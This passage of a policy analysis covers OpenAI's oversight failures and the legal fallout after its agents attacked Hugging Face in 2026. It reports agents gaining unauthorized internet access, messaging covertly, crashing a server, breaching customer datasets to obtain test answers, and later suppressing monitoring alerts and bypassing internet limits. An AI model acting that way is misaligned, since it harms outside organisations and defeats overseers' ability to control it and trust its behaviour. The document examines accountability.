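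Not For Private Gain reconstructs the events from journalism and OpenAI's reports. About two months before the attack, models in training gained unauthorized access to the internet. From 12 May, agents that should have been unable to communicate were exchanging messages. A team at OpenAI noticed the messages that month but didn't understand their significance. On 27 June, responders linked suspicious activity to a test of the models' hacking abilities, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the hacking tests on 7 July.

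The attack followed within days and involved about 700 agents over roughly two and a half days. OpenAI didn't realise for a week that its models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had disclosed the attack and reported it to law enforcement. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to obtain answers to a cybersecurity test and had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

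OpenAI's decisions on 27 June and 7 July look worse than the missed warning in May. A team that sees an odd exchange of messages may reasonably not recognise a new kind of failure. But by July OpenAI knew the agents had caused trouble in its own systems, and it restarted the same kind of test after a partial repair. OpenAI has also acknowledged that the monitors it uses to read models' reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". Running them would have been an ordinary precaution, and a few months earlier OpenAI had publicly stressed the importance of monitoring models used inside the company.

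### Did the incident breach the mission-only rule?

The coalition's rating of "potentially noncompliant" is fair, but the evidence doesn't establish a violation. Everything known about the decisions before the attack concerns employees, whom the rule doesn't cover. A bad decision also doesn't prove a forbidden motive, since engineers may restart a test because they wrongly believe they have fixed the problem.

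What the directors knew could still matter. If they knew in early July that agents had repeatedly got out of their test environments, and let testing continue to meet a launch date, they would probably have broken the rule. If they didn't know, the reason would matter, because Delaware courts expect directors to make a good-faith effort to ensure that reports of a company's most serious risks reach them. At OpenAI, the escape of a dangerous model must be among those risks. Minutes and internal reports could show whether the directors knew, but OpenAI hasn't published them.

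Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told the SSC about the earlier containment failures. The committee should have been told, because the failures concerned safety practices in model development, which it oversees. Its power to require safeguards is of little use if staff classify a warning as a routine technical fault. If the committee was told, the coalition would want to know why it let the tests resume.

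After the attack, OpenAI announced that the committee would oversee the company's investigation. That is the right role for it, but the committee would also need to examine its own conduct, which is a good reason to involve outsiders. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, published an independent investigation on 26 August, but it covered the agents' behaviour and can't establish what the directors knew.

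### The later pauses and the shelved release

OpenAI slowed its work several times after the attack. After pauses in August, it restarted its largest training run on 28 August. In late September it stopped training, testing and some internal use of its most capable models after an agent got around limits on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). A few days later, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new version of its flagship model, because it didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

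It is unclear whether the SSC required these steps, approved them, or merely learned of them. This matters most for the shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra, because halting a release is the committee's clearest power. If the committee stopped the release, the condition worked as the attorneys general intended. A decision by managers alone may still have been right, but it would not be evidence that the Foundation's oversight works.

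These decisions suggest that OpenAI didn't always yield to commercial pressure. *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that the company had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Delaying a flagship product was therefore presumably costly, but releasing an unreliable model while several regulators were investigating could have cost more. So the pauses are good evidence that OpenAI took the danger seriously, and weaker evidence that its directors ignored shareholders' interests. OpenAI also kept releasing less powerful products, such as GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model for tasks like processing invoices, which came out in October.

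### Does Paul Christiano's appointment meet the condition?

Christiano joined the Foundation's board on 9 September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline for having a second director who serves only on that board. His appointment very probably meets the condition, even though he was a new director.

The doubt comes from California's phrase "at least one current NFP director", which could mean that one of the original directors had to leave the PBC's board. None is known to have done so. But "current" can also describe someone who is a director when the deadline arrives, as Christiano was, and Delaware's version supports that reading. OpenAI's critics support it too. In September the coalition asked OpenAI to "name" a second Foundation-only director, without insisting on an existing one, and the *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that Christiano "met that requirement, but just barely". His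 seat as a non-voting observer at PBC meetings doesn't disqualify him, because an observer isn't a director.

The appointment did little to reduce the overlap between the boards. With Vélez and Vince on both, two of the Foundation's eleven directors (about 18%) now serve only on its board, compared with one of eight (about 13%) at the closing. A director with real expertise in AI safety is useful whatever the motive for choosing him, though the campaigners may be right to suspect a public-relations move, since OpenAI was under heavy criticism over safety at the time.

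### The first mission report

The PBC's first public report on its progress toward the mission was due around the end of October 2026. Not For Private Gain found in early September that it had not yet appeared. It isn't clear whether OpenAI has published the report since, so how the report treats safety is also unclear.

OpenAI must publish the report "at least annually", which most naturally means within a year of the closing, but it could argue that a report covering 2026 should come out after the year ends. A short delay would be a minor breach at most. It would matter more than usual, though, because the report would be OpenAI's first formal occasion to explain the Hugging Face incident in terms of its mission.

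The coalition asked for eight topics in the report. The most useful would be how and when staff told the SSC about safety incidents, and how the committee responded. The coalition also asked for the committee's funding and staffing figures, so that readers can compare years, and asked whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyer. The memorandum does not explicitly require any of this, but a report that left out the year's most serious safety failure would do little to "demonstrate" progress.

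OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. Engineers may learn a lot from it about what went wrong, but it can't replace the yearly report, which is supposed to cover the company's overall progress toward its mission.

### What happens to the Foundation's powers if OpenAI lists?

OpenAI now aims to go public in 2027. A funding round in November 2026 was a step towards that, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, which relays a CNBC report. CNBC put the round at $15 billion, somewhat more than Bloomberg did.

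A listing wouldn't by itself remove the Foundation's Class N powers, but no public document yet shows whether the Foundation would keep them all, and investors may press for changes before they buy. The coalition is asking OpenAI to confirm that the powers would survive, and it wants the Foundation to publish its written approval if the listing involves any action that needs one. Publishing the approval would be an easy way to reassure the public.

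Campaigners had already taken their concerns to Bonta in May 2026. In a press release from the Economic Security Project, Catherine Bracy of TechEquity argued that OpenAI's pursuit of commercial interests "directly conflicts" with its mission and with its commitments to Bonta. He can't rewrite the memorandum on his own, but a company that wants to go public will be keen to avoid a dispute with its regulator, which gives him some leverage over the terms.

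### California's investigation

In September 2026, Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident. He served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, on 30 September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company looked forward to working with Bonta's office and would provide information about the incident.

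In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the California Attorney General's Office filed on 16 November, Bonta accuses OpenAI of continuing to "stonewall". He says the company answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

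If that is accurate, it casts some doubt on the coalition's presumption that OpenAI was meeting one of the conditions. The memorandum requires OpenAI to give Bonta's office timely information about its operations for their regular meetings. A company could cooperate at those meetings and still resist a subpoena, perhaps for legitimate legal reasons, but Bonta plainly doesn't think he has the information he needs.

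Xinhua reported that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, the complaint alleges. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these were cases OpenAI reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial, but if OpenAI left out more than 50 incidents, the public cannot check how serious those were.

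### The lawsuit and the memorandum

Bonta sued both the Foundation and the PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. He alleges that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by misleading the public about its safeguards and letting agents enter other organisations' systems. He also alleges a public nuisance (an interference with rights that a community shares), arguing that the danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing.

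Neither claim is for breach of the memorandum or of charity law. In the complaint's opening paragraphs, Bonta relies on OpenAI's public assurances about safety and describes it as "a leading artificial intelligence business", but doesn't mention the memorandum or the charitable mission. He can win without them, though he could still use both as evidence, for example to show that OpenAI had promised its regulator to put safety first.

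He had good practical reasons to choose these claims. He would need to show what directors considered in order to prove a breach of the mission-only rule. He can support the claim that OpenAI misled people by comparing its statements with its conduct, and OpenAI has already admitted that its monitors weren't running. The Unfair Competition Law also provides penalties, which the memorandum lacks.

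California's AI safety law, SB 53, allows much larger penalties, up to $1 million per violation, and covers developers who break their own published safety rules. Bonta may have avoided relying on it because, according to Not For Private Gain, the rules OpenAI published under that law mostly concern models it has released to outsiders. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models.

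Bonta is asking for penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000, which OpenAI earned in about five minutes in the third quarter. The total would be far larger if the court counted a separate violation for every person OpenAI had misled. The Foundation would presumably pay its share out of charitable money, which Bonta is responsible for protecting.

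The court orders Bonta is seeking matter more than the fines. He wants a judge to make OpenAI stop the alleged practices, give up any profits from them, and end the nuisance. An order against running risky tests without monitoring could restrain OpenAI's training more directly than the SSC's published powers do. The evidence OpenAI has to hand over might also show whether the committee knew about the earlier incidents.

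When Bonta accepted the recapitalization in October 2025, he said in an announcement from the California Attorney General's Office that the concessions he had secured ensured "safety will be prioritized". Thirteen months later, in the lawsuit, he blamed the attack on a culture at OpenAI that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". If he is right about the culture, the conditions did not ensure that safety was prioritized, even if OpenAI complied with all of them.

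### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's main objection, as Pusateri told CBS News in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, is that Bonta's suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has found. He said OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address its models' behaviour. The measures he cited, according to Boone, were detailed technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards, and a framework for identifying when agents act against the company's instructions or goals. The company has also promised more isolated test environments and tighter limits on internet access.

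The complaint about unequal treatment has some merit. Models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organisations' systems, and Bonta said in September that his office was examining Anthropic too, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. But Not For Private Gain identifies important differences. The other companies' incidents came from test environments that an outside vendor had set up wrongly, while OpenAI's agents broke through the company's own barriers, coordinated on a large scale, and did so during training as well as testing. OpenAI also had early warnings, and only OpenAI had promised two attorneys general that its directors would put the mission first on safety.

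OpenAI's claim to transparency is harder to assess. It has published a lot, including unflattering details. In early October it disclosed that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. Bonta uses this finding against OpenAI in the complaint, and a company sued over its own disclosures may become less willing to make them. But the gap between 27 incidents and more than 80 suggests that OpenAI's openness was limited well before the lawsuit.

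No court had ruled on the allegations when Bonta filed the suit, and the case is still at an early stage.

### Other plaintiffs, other states and Delaware

Four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, have sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX under the same California law. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they cite incidents at several companies and ask only for court orders. Unlike Bonta, they must show that they lost money or property, because they are private plaintiffs. Their case is also about the industry's conduct in general, so it can't directly enforce OpenAI's conditions.

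On 14 October the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents and safeguards, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. A coalition of state attorneys general has also pressed OpenAI to be more open about the breach (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

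It isn't clear whether Delaware joined that coalition or acted on its own over the incident. Jennings may be using her regular private meetings with OpenAI instead. In some ways she is better placed than Bonta to examine the central question about July 2026, because Delaware law governs both boards. She could ask what the directors knew about the earlier escapes and whether anyone weighed the downsides of stopping the tests.
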